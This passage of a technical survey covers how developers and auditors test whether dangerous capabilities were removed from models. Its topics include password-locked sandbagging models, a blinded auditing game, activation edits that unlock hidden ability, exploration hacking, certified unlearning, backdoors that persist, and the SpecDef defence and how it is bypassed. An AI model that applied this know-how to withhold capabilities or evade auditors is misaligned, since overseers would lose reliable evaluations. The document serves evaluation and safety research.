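This is weak evidence about data exclusion in general. A fact that appears in ten documents will probably still appear in some of them after half are removed. o4-mini and gpt-oss also differ in ways besides filtering, and those differences could have hidden a small effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly from further training on biology text. But they did not train gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed, which they say might have raised its scores.

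### Inkling, released in July 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the 975 billion weights of its model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. One of these organisations, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

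Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. This method resembles the first stage of OpenAI's test and doesn't measure how much the model could learn from hazardous text.

The company published no scores for these variants, so outsiders cannot tell how much fine-tuning raised the scores or how close they came to any danger level. The safety scores in the model card, such as 98.6% on StrongREJECT, measure how the model responds to harmful requests. The card also mentions filtering data "to advance safety or other objectives", but does not specify which subjects the filter covered or how much data it removed. In its article on open weights, the company treats using data curation to reduce dangerous capabilities as an open research question.

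OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both judged their models partly against other open models. That standard can shift because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. Thinking Machines Lab says that finding a model does not advance the frontier is important but not sufficient.

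### Budgets and missing documents

When a developer tests its own model, it chooses the attacker's budget, the training data and when to stop. OpenAI assumed a large budget but used it mainly for reinforcement learning. The researchers who tested Evo 2 used far less computing power, but they trained the model on the kind of data its developers had excluded. In this respect, the smaller test was a more direct check for missing knowledge, and a larger budget for the wrong kind of training would not make up the difference.

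There is no agreed way to choose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do under realistic tampering. Black and colleagues call for "rule-out" evaluations but leave open how to build them. These would be designed to be sensitive enough that a negative result would justify confidence that a harm is absent or acceptably unlikely.

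Outsiders who have a model's weights can extend the developer's tests, but they also need to know what data was left out. Evo 2's training data is public, so researchers could identify the excluded viruses and find their sequences elsewhere. OpenAI describes its filter only in general terms, so outsiders have to guess which documents to put back. If the model's scores stay low after they train it on those documents, they may have chosen the wrong ones.

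## Internal search and fine-tuning compared on models with a hidden capability

When a test of a released model finds nothing, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the test missed a capability. To learn how often a method misses one, researchers take a model with a known capability, make it withhold that capability, and see which methods bring it back. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. The experiments test the second line of the three-line argument, that the search would have found the capability if the model had it.

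### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) trained models to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there and gave them a score to aim for. They then tried to bring out the ability without the password.

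The models had about 7 billion weights and were locked on four kinds of task: writing code, explaining mistakes in code, solving maths problems and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. On the tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One worked solution could hardly have taught a model to solve thousands of other maths problems, so the ability must have been in the weights already. MMLU took a few hundred examples. The right choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, while a full written solution contains much more information about what a good answer looks like.

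Training on one group of problems usually restored performance on the others, even when each group had its own password. Poor demonstrations worked less well. After training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the scores they reached with the password, however many answers they saw.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability on both coding tasks. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so produced few correct answers to reward.

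A lock that researchers add to a finished model might be unusually easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models, with 18 million weights, that had the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount.

### The 2025 benchmark

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several elicitation methods on locked models. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. *The Elicitation Game* recommended using fine-tuning wherever possible.

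It also introduced a harder kind of password-locked model, in which circuit breaking scrambles the activations whenever the password is missing.

### A game in which the auditors did not know the answer

In those experiments, the people testing the methods knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a blinded test at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared ten models, five for a practice game and five for the final. In each set, two models withheld an ability and three were harmless. A second team of three or four auditors received the models' weights and test scores, plus a small trusted model for comparison, and had to identify which models were withholding an ability and on which tests.

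In the practice game, the first team made only a token effort to mislead the auditors, who caught one of the two locked models and raised no false alarms. The final was much harder because both locked models imitated a real weaker model, and some models had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which training was allowed. The table shows the auditors' estimates of how likely each model was to be withholding an ability.

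| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Withheld ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Withheld ability on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the trusted model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

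A verdict counted as correct if the auditors gave a locked model at least a 90% probability of being locked, or a harmless one at most 50%. The auditors got one model right without training and two with it, which was worse than guessing. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the scoring rules probably led the auditors to exaggerate their confidence.

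### How probes and training did in the game

The auditors trained their probes to detect deception rather than the answers to questions, using statements that the model had processed under an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They then applied the probes while the model took the tests. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when Cedar received its password. The auditors mostly read transcripts and tried prompts, but their verdicts would have been somewhat better if they had relied on the probes.

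The auditors had reasons to distrust the probes. Double negatives triggered them in Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. Oak's probes gave no stronger sign of deception when the model was withholding its capability than when it had its password. A check that any search could use kept the auditors from being misled by Oak's probes. They told each model to underperform and checked whether its probe scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the auditors discarded them.

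Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, written by a stronger model, worked much better. It raised Cedar above its password score on every test, and the gains were largest where Cedar had been withholding most. The auditors also trained Oak on tasks other than hacking, but this did not improve its hacking, because hacking was the only capability Oak withheld. They ran out of time before they could train it on a hacking task. When Taylor and colleagues later gave Oak one hacking demonstration, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

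That result would probably have exposed Oak, but it also overstates Oak's hidden capability, since the password raised the score by only 13 points. The harmless models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it, and the trusted model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

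Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. To find out the most a model can do, a developer can use its score after training, whatever caused the gain. But that score doesn't reveal whether the model had the ability before training, because training improved harmless models too.

Once the game was over, the researchers tried several more internal methods:

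- Probes trained to recognise sandbagging itself did about as well as the deception probes, and also missed Oak.
- Adding random noise to the weights sometimes improved performance. The best score at any noise level averaged 9% above normal on tasks where a model was withholding, and 4% above normal where it was not, which is too small a difference to rely on.
- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, turned up some suspicious ones in Cedar and Oak. But in the ordinary model from which both were made, the most active feature during tests had to do with refusing unethical requests, and it could have caused a false alarm.

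The researchers already knew which models were locked, so these results don't show that blinded auditors would have succeeded with these methods. The game also had only one team of auditors, and both locked models in the final came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model works out for itself.

### Changing activations instead of weights

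Several papers in 2026 challenged the benchmark's verdict on steering. Le and colleagues argue that it had tested the wrong kind of edit. They record a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it withholds, and take v to be the direction from the average withholding state to the average honest one. They then set the activations' position along v to the honest value t:

h̃ = h − (h·v)v + tv

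where v has length 1. With t at zero, this is the erasing step used in amnesic probing. Steering would instead add the same amount to every activation, wherever it started.

The difference matters because the lock releases mostly past a threshold. In one model with 1.5 billion weights, the position along v was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was honest. As the researchers moved it from one to the other, accuracy stayed low for most of the first half, then rose sharply about 61% of the way along, at a position of roughly 31. Setting the position to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered about a third of the hidden ability on average, while setting it to the honest value recovered 98%. The edit is the same for every question, so it cannot have supplied the answers.

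Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain why the choice of layer also matters. In their account, early layers add a signal to the activations to withhold the ability, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. An edit therefore has to come after the last layer that adds the signal and before the answer is determined. An edit at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs without circuit breaking.

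Both methods copy an honest state. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) instead uses correct answers to a few questions. It searches for a single vector that can be added to the activations at one layer to make the right answer to every question score highest. A vector that does this exactly tends to overfit to the questions. With 40 questions, it scored 92% on those but only 61% on new ones. A less exact version, which uses only the five directions that affect the answers most, scored 84% on the original questions and 85% on new ones.

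Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They measured which attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, stopped varying together in activity when a model withheld its ability. In Mistral-24B, which they had told to underperform, switching off the selected heads raised the MMLU score from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads did not help. They then trained the selected heads on four correct demonstrations, which makes this partly a fine-tuning method.

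| Method | Models | Result | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, honest state at up to five layers | 11 models, 1.5 to 32 billion weights | 94% to 101% of the hidden ability | 90% to 103% |
| Tan and colleagues, honest state at one layer | 3 models, 7 to 8 billion weights | Median of 96% of the hidden ability | Not compared |
| Tan and colleagues, vector from 40 correct answers | 3 models, 7 to 8 billion weights, each locked in two ways | 85% accuracy, up from 5% | 88% accuracy |
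| Niyigaba and colleagues, adjusted attention heads | 4 models, 20 to 70 billion weights | 64% to 77% on MMLU | 62% to 74% |

On these models, changing activations matches fine-tuning. The comparison with Niyigaba and colleagues' method is the least certain, because fine-tuning, like their method, had only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock MMLU. On the 2025 benchmark's own password-locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues' method scored about 52% and fine-tuning scored between 18% and 39%. But putting five worked examples in the prompt scored 51% and 58%, so these locks were a weak test of either method. Le and colleagues recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden ability in two of the benchmark's models and 44% in a third.

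Many of the locked models were also easier to identify than Cedar. The six in *Activation Flow* averaged 5% on four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. A model can be wrong that often only if it can tell which answer is right, so the low score revealed the hidden knowledge in a way that a score of 25% after unlearning would not. The low score also means that the right answer was still affecting the output, so the edit only had to change that effect.

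### When both tests fail

Circuit breaking stopped most of these edits. Tan and colleagues' single-layer edit failed on all 15 of their circuit-broken models. On Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model, copying the honest state slightly lowered the score, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability. The password still brought out the ability, so anyone relying on either test would have wrongly concluded that it was absent.

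Fine-tuning sometimes works on such models. Niyigaba and colleagues reached 58% on one of the benchmark's circuit-broken models by fine-tuning on four demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues describe the benchmark as showing that fine-tuning works and that steering fails specifically on circuit-broken models. This is a narrower claim about steering than the one Le and colleagues set out to refute.

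The scoring method can also hide a failure. On a circuit-broken model from the benchmark, copying the honest state seemed to recover 89% of the ability when Le and colleagues checked only which answer letter the model ranked highest. When the model generated free text instead, much of it was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35%.

### What an auditor would have to know already

To copy an honest state, an auditor needs a few cases where they know the model is showing its full ability. Two to five pairs of examples were enough for Le and colleagues, but they used the password to get them. They acknowledge that finding a trustworthy honest state is the hard part when a model never behaves honestly unprompted.

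The examples used to find a direction don't have to be about the hidden subject. In models locked on both school science and hazardous biology, a direction found with school science questions also unlocked the ability to answer hazardous biology questions from WMDP. However, a direction from models told to underperform recovered almost nothing in models trained to underperform, so the examples must involve the same kind of hiding. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction on school science without using the password, they recovered only about 28% of the ability on WMDP.

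An unlearned model may not show the capability in any state that researchers could copy, but they can use the original model instead. Researchers did this with the unlearning method RMU, comparing activations from before and after unlearning, and recovered most of the lost biology score. The developer has the original model, but an outside auditor often doesn't.

*Activation Flow* does not require an honest state, but like fine-tuning on demonstrations, it requires someone who knows the right answers. For hazardous knowledge, someone has to write hazardous questions and answer them. If a model's hidden ability exceeded that of any human expert, nobody could write good demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues name this as a case where fine-tuning may be unreliable. The auditor also has to guess which ability to look for. The auditors who trained Oak on reasoning and coding had no way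 of knowing that they should have trained it on hacking.

Niyigaba and colleagues found a method that partly avoids the need for the password. They started the model's answer with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct option, then used the resulting activations in place of those from the honest state. This works only if the phrase already brings out some of the ability.

### The tests side by side

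Internal search can mean reading the activations with a probe or changing them, and the two have different weaknesses.

| | Probing activations | Changing activations | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Activations, and labelled examples of right answers or of deception | The ability to edit activations, and either an honest state or right answers | The ability to change weights, and either good demonstrations or a way to score answers |
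| What a positive result shows | The activations carry something related to the label, which may be a harmless habit | The ability was there, if the edit could not have carried the answers | The model can reach this score after training, but may have learned part of it during the test |
| What a negative result shows | Little about the weights | Little, unless the honest state came from the same kind of hiding | More, if the same training unlocks comparable models and used the right task |
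| Cost | Lowest: one run of the model per question | Low to moderate: repeated runs to find the layer and direction | Highest: a training run for each task and setting |
| How it fails | Decoy habits set it off, and narrow withholding escapes it | Circuit breaking, or no honest state to copy | Weak demonstrations, too few examples, the wrong task, or a model that resists training |

An auditor can combine the tests by running probes, which are quick, on every task and using the results to help decide where to spend time on training. In the game, probes pointed to Cedar before any training did, but they would not have led the auditors to Oak's hacking.

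### Training that teaches, and models that resist it

The noughts-and-crosses result is an extreme case of a test teaching the ability it was meant to reveal. Even bad demonstrations can raise a score. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on more answers from the weak model they were already imitating, performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Auditors can avoid this problem by using independent facts when they test knowledge, but not when they test skills such as hacking. For skills, they can give the same demonstration to a model they trust, as they did with noughts and crosses, and look for a much larger gain in the suspect model. The trusted model should be about as capable as the suspect one, because a small model may have less room to improve or learn more slowly.

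A model might also respond to training in ways that keep an ability hidden. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that performs well on any task it recognises as training, so training does little to change it, and it continues to withhold the ability elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid good answers so consistently that there is almost nothing to reward, which researchers call exploration hacking.

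Some arithmetic shows how this could work. In each round of one of Greenblatt and colleagues' reinforcement methods, the model made 640 attempts. If it succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a round contained no success at all would be

0.999⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 53%

so the training would soon find something to reinforce. If it succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, the chance would be over 99%, and most training runs of 50 rounds would end without a single success. Demonstrations avoid this problem because they show the model a good answer directly.

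A developer who wanted to hide an ability from auditors could also make the model hard to fine-tune. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test that case. Their password-locked models follow a fixed rule and do not resist training, and the same is true of Cedar and Oak. The success of fine-tuning on these models is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a model that was trying to hide its abilities.

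## Stating removal as a claim about an attacker's budget

A developer that has made a model unlearn a capability, or left out the data that teaches it, may want to certify that the capability is absent. In unlearning research, "certified" already has a precise meaning, but it applies to training records, such as one person's photographs, not to capabilities.

### What "certified" already means

Guo and colleagues introduced the definition in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). It compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted records. Both procedures involve chance, so each has a range of possible results with different probabilities. Removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

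P(unlearned model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in T) + δ

P(retrained model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model in T) + δ

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, if retraining would produce a certain kind of model 10% of the time, unlearning may produce that kind at most 16.5% of the time. If both numbers are zero, unlearning produces each kind of model exactly as often as retraining does, so nobody could tell from a model which procedure made it.

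An update can reveal that a deleted record was used in training even if it brings the weights close to those of a retrained model. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) repeats an example from Guo and colleagues in which one weight is exactly zero if a record was absent from training. An approximate update leaves that weight tiny but not zero, which shows that the record was present. Certified methods therefore add random noise.

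Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, describe the usual procedure. A Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss, moves the weights close to where retraining would have put them. The developer then adds noise to every weight, with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is a proven limit on the distance to the retrained weights. With the values above, σ is about 9.7Δ. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, that much noise on each one would move the model about 800,000 times as far as Δ, so the method is practical only if Δ is minute.

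Proving a limit on Δ requires strong assumptions. Basaran and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Linear models with suitable regularisation meet this condition, and *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes Guo and colleagues' algorithms as methods for linear models. A language model's loss is not strongly convex, but Kuang and Xia cite later guarantees for neural networks that use noisy fine-tuning. However, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues warn in *The Unseen Threat* (2026) that the main frameworks assume a unique solution or a unique long-run distribution, which may limit their use on complex models.

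Exact deletion is possible for some simple models. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers whose features people design in advance. Only the output layer depends on the training data, through sums over the records, so deleting a record mostly means subtracting its share and solving for the layer again. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining every time, apart from rounding. But with hand-designed features, the classifier was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10. Using features from a large network that other people had trained raised accuracy to 98%, but then the guarantee didn't cover that network's training data.

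### Deleting records and deleting a capability

Exactly deleting training records can still leave a capability in place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding altered images to its training data, so that a trigger in a picture made the classifier give the wrong answer. They assumed the defender knew about only 10% of the altered images. Retraining without those images is exact deletion by definition, but the trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time because the classifier learned it again from the other 90%.

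A developer who deletes the hazardous papers it can find is in much the same position. Membership inference is a common test of whether a model trained on a particular text. Deeb and Roger object that it estimates whether a record is absent from the training data, while preventing misuse depends on whether the model knows the fact.

The definition can also be too strict. Suppose unlearning destroyed every trace of a capability but left the weights looking unlike anything training would produce. The model would fail certification because anyone could distinguish it from a retrained model, even though nobody could recover the capability.

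Hsu and colleagues found another gap. They changed forgotten images very slightly and looked for cases in which the unlearned classifier still recognised the changed image but a retrained one did not. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images had such versions. They also prove that certified models can differ in this way, but the theorem is weak at strict settings. It says that adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, become easier to tell apart with probability

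2δ / (1 − e^(−ε))

which is about 1 in 20,000 for the values of ε and δ used above. A further proof, that disagreement near a sample is inevitable, assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. The measured 7% is the better reason for concern, and it suggests that a developer should test altered versions of the forgotten questions as well as the originals.

### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

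Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score computed from a model's outputs can establish that knowledge is gone. Given the original model f and any model g that passes a test based on such a score, one can build a third model that has the same outputs as g on every input. Its hidden layer also contains all the features of f, connected to the output by weights of zero. The third model therefore gets the same score as g, but a linear probe can recover from it whatever it could recover from f.

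This happened with their backdoor in a trained network. An edit to the last layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, far lower than retraining had. Probes still found the trigger in earlier layers, and it worked again after one to ten steps of training. In one version, a single step on 120 clean images and 8 altered ones was enough to restore it. The same step had almost no effect on a network that had never had the backdoor.

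The proof covers scores of the model as it stands, so it doesn't rule out tests that train the model first. In the constructed example, fine-tuning would probably succeed because the features of f are active. The gradient of a weight depends on the activation it multiplies, so training can raise a weight from zero when that activation is nonzero. The closed gate described earlier was harder to open because the activation was zero.

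### A claim with a budget in it

A developer can instead make a claim about attackers: someone with this data, this much compute, this skill and this access can bring the model to at most this score. Deeb and Roger's formula has nearly this form, with the developer choosing the unlearning method and the attacker choosing the attack. Adding a budget B to their formula gives

U* = argmin_U max_{Attack in B} E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))]

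As before, the attacker trains on T and takes the test on V. Once the developer has chosen a method, the certificate is the claim that the maximum score is at most s.

Nobody can try every attack in B, so the best score found is only a lower bound on the maximum, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. Inferring "no attack within this budget exceeds s" from "our best attack reached s" requires a judgement about how good the attacks were.

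Deeb and Roger sort existing tests by the attacker they represent. In abridged form:

| Attacker | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| An ordinary user with no bad intent | How often direct questions reveal the knowledge |
| Someone who lacks the facts and tries jailbreaks or edits to activations | The success rate of such attacks, or accuracy on V after training on T |
| Someone with relevant material but limited compute | How many steps or examples relearning takes |

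A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a certificate that doesn't name its attacker has no clear meaning.

### Measuring each part of the budget

**Data.** The developer should state how much text the attacker has, its subject, its form and how it relates to the test. The developer should give both the number of different examples and the number processed, because an attack may go through the same text several times. O'Brien and colleagues compared the largest attacks in earlier work with their own. The last column multiplies steps by examples per step. These products are upper limits because the comparison lists the maximum of each quantity separately.

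| Work | Different examples | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 8 | 32 |
| *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

A defence could survive the smallest of these attacks and fail against the largest, and papers would report both results as tests of relearning.

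An attacker's compute is better measured in arithmetic operations than in hours or dollars, which depend on the chips, the software and the date. Training a model with P weights on D tokens takes about 6PD operations.

Skill has no unit of measurement, so a developer can only report how many hours its testers spent, which methods they tried and which settings they searched. The TAR defence held at one learning rate and collapsed at the next, so an attacker who knows to try a second setting is much more dangerous than one who doesn't. A developer can also calibrate its testers by giving them a model with a known hidden capability and recording how much of that capability they recover.

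An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model has to get past any filters and monitors the developer runs. Someone who can fine-tune the model through the developer's service can change its weights, but the developer sees the training data. Someone with published weights can modify the model in any way, including editing activations and removing layers.

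The score limit s depends on the test. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer choices from WMDP's biology part without the questions, and the models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. A limit of 50% on the ordinary test would therefore be hard to interpret. Scoring each answer separately gives a clearer result. On that version, their unfiltered model got 36.3% and their strictly filtered model got 24.4%, which is about what guessing would give.

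### A certificate for a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, provide enough detail for a worked example. The attack went twice through a collection of biology papers, 305 million tokens in all, so it used about 150 million different tokens. Its compute was

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The same formula gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations for the original training on 550 billion tokens, so the attack took roughly 0.06% as many.

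The attack took 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two H200 chips), or 0.2% of the roughly 15,600 H100 chip-hours used for the original training. This is nearly four times its share of operations, mainly because the attack used its chips less efficiently. A better-equipped attacker could run the same training in less time, so a limit in hours would have overstated the protection.

A certificate based on this test might read:

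> Fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and 16 examples per step, raises the model's score to no more than s on WMDP biology questions, with each answer scored separately. We tested this in four runs, two updating all the weights and two using LoRA.

O'Brien and colleagues show the scores after the attack only as curves, so s would have to come from their graph.

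Four failed runs are limited evidence that an attacker would fail. If an attacker picked settings at random from the same range as the testers, and each attempt had a 50% chance of beating s, all four of the testers' runs would still have failed 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 20 would succeed, the developer would need 59 failures in a row. A real attacker would also make several attempts and keep the best result.

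The claim doesn't cover larger budgets. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50, so an attacker could easily afford ten times as much, and the test doesn't show what would happen then. Data limits an attacker more than computing does. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, but they also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the success of training on it.

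The claim can also fail at far less compute if the attacker uses different data. The filtered model that passed 60% in the learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues had trained on WMDP questions instead of papers. It started at 40.8% and needed about 126 steps of six questions each, or fewer than 800 questions. If each question is about 100 tokens long, the attack took around one four-thousandth as much compute as the one with papers.

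Some of the gain probably came from learning to exploit the answer choices, and some from questions that share information. The result would still falsify a certificate stating that the model would score below 60% on the ordinary test after "any fine-tuning within 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations". The developer has to specify the kind of data and the version of the test, or leave a wide margin.

The claim also doesn't cover facts supplied in the prompt, which the filtered models could use. Attacks on the activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when each answer was scored separately. This again suggests that the model had learned to answer a type of question rather than recovered facts.

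### What slowing an attacker is worth

A developer might try to lower the maximum by making the model harder to train. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that a capable attacker with modest resources can undo the effect of a broad class of such methods.

Training adjusts the weights in steps that reduce the loss, and the loss's maximum curvature, L, limits how large each step can safely be. The largest safe learning rate is about 1/L, so higher curvature means training takes more steps. The SpecDef defence raises L by taking the largest singular values of some weight matrices, which measure how far a matrix can stretch its input, and multiplying them by a large number α. It then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs.

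Under standard assumptions about the network and its data, they show that changing the weight matrices is the only way for a method of this type to raise the curvature without limit. The attacker can reverse the change by splitting each matrix into k matrices whose product is the original. If the largest singular value was M, each new matrix needs one of only

M^(1/k)

and a network with n layers gains at most (k − 1)n more. With M at one billion and k at 4, the value drops to about 180. The developer can multiply M by a thousand at no cost, but the attacker answers by adding a few layers.

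Rosati and colleagues found this pattern when they applied SpecDef to one layer of an unlearned Llama model and then attacked it. At α = 100,000, fine-tuning brought the WMDP biology score back above 60% after the attacker added one layer. This took two added layers at α = 1 million and three at α = 1 billion. When they protected every layer of a small model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make it about four times larger at α = 100,000 and ten times larger at α = 10 million. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

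This would seriously hinder someone with one cheap chip but barely affect a well-funded group. A certificate should therefore credit a method that slows training only with the compute needed to get around it. If the assumed attacker knows how to add layers, a defence that makes ordinary training take a million times as many steps might increase the attacker's compute only tenfold. The theorems don't apply to methods that remove information, because an attacker who restores the speed of training still has to supply the missing information.

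### When a certificate goes out of date

A limit in operations doesn't change with time, but the number of people who can reach it does. Suppose the developer tested an attack of C operations, the assumed attacker can afford c today, and the price of an operation halves every h years. The attacker can afford the tested attack after

h × log₂(C/c) years

If the developer tested attacks costing 100 times what the attacker can afford and prices halve every two years, the margin lasts about 13 years. If prices halve every year, it lasts less than seven. After that, the developer has no evidence about the attacks its assumed attacker can run. The filtered model has no such margin because almost anyone can already pay for the attack that O'Brien and colleagues tested, so its protection depends on how hard the data is to get.

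Other parts of the budget can change suddenly. Someone may publish a suitable dataset, or a better fine-tuning method may let anyone with a downloaded program carry out an attack that once needed an expert. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if it fails. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so a certificate for an open model has to cover future attackers as well as those at release.

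### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation, guarding against under-elicitation and sandbagging, and matching what realistic misusers could do. The code lists fine-tuning among the methods. Each developer decides how much data and compute to assume an attacker has, based on its own view of realistic misuse, so two companies could follow the code and test against very different budgets.

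Company frameworks have taken a similar approach. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to assume that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Anthropic therefore had to test versions without safety training and allow for fine-tuning and other resources that a realistic attacker would have. OpenAI, under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, tests versions that rarely refuse to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract.

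Developers have sometimes added safeguards because they could not show that a capability was absent. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it strengthened protections on Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. A company can add such safeguards while it hosts the model, but it cannot add filters after publishing the weights.

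When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines the whole argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template uses an inability argument about cyberattacks, which claims that the model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, derives test tasks from each, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the main claim. The attacker's budget belongs in the test specification, since a failed task counts as inability only if the testers tried at least as hard as the attacker would.

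O'Brien and colleagues cite several works arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks the machinery for a harmful behaviour. SpecDef is a counterexample because it removed no knowledge, yet it withstood ordinary fine-tuning at every learning rate tested. Three newer optimisers also failed against its strongest settings. Resistance supports an inability argument only if the developer can also show that the model still learns other things normally.

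### What internal evidence can add

An attacker who has the weights can train a probe and take answers from it instead of from the model, so probing is one of the attacks in B. The maximum accuracy over B is therefore at least the probe's accuracy. If a certificate caps accuracy at 40% and a probe within the budget reaches 60%, the certificate is false, regardless of what fine-tuning achieves. Erasing the directions that RMU had added similarly showed, without any training, that the capability had not been removed.

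A failed probe is one failed attack, and a cheap one, so it adds little to the case that stronger attacks would fail.

Testers can also use internal evidence to decide where to spend their budget. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train a probe at every layer of an unlearned network and note where its score falls outside the range for several networks retrained without the forgotten data. A score above the range suggests hidden information, and a score below it means that the edit erased more than retraining would have. In the backdoor experiment, probes found the trigger in the layers below the edit, which suggested that a little training might reconnect it. A developer could use these results to choose which layers to fine-tune, or which activations to restore, before trying more demanding attacks on the whole model.

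Comparing activations cannot establish the upper limit, because the weights may hold more even when the activations match. A developer can rule that out only by knowing how the weights were produced, as with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' hand-designed classifiers or a model whose training data never contained the answer. Even then, the developer has to test how quickly an attacker can teach the model the answer.
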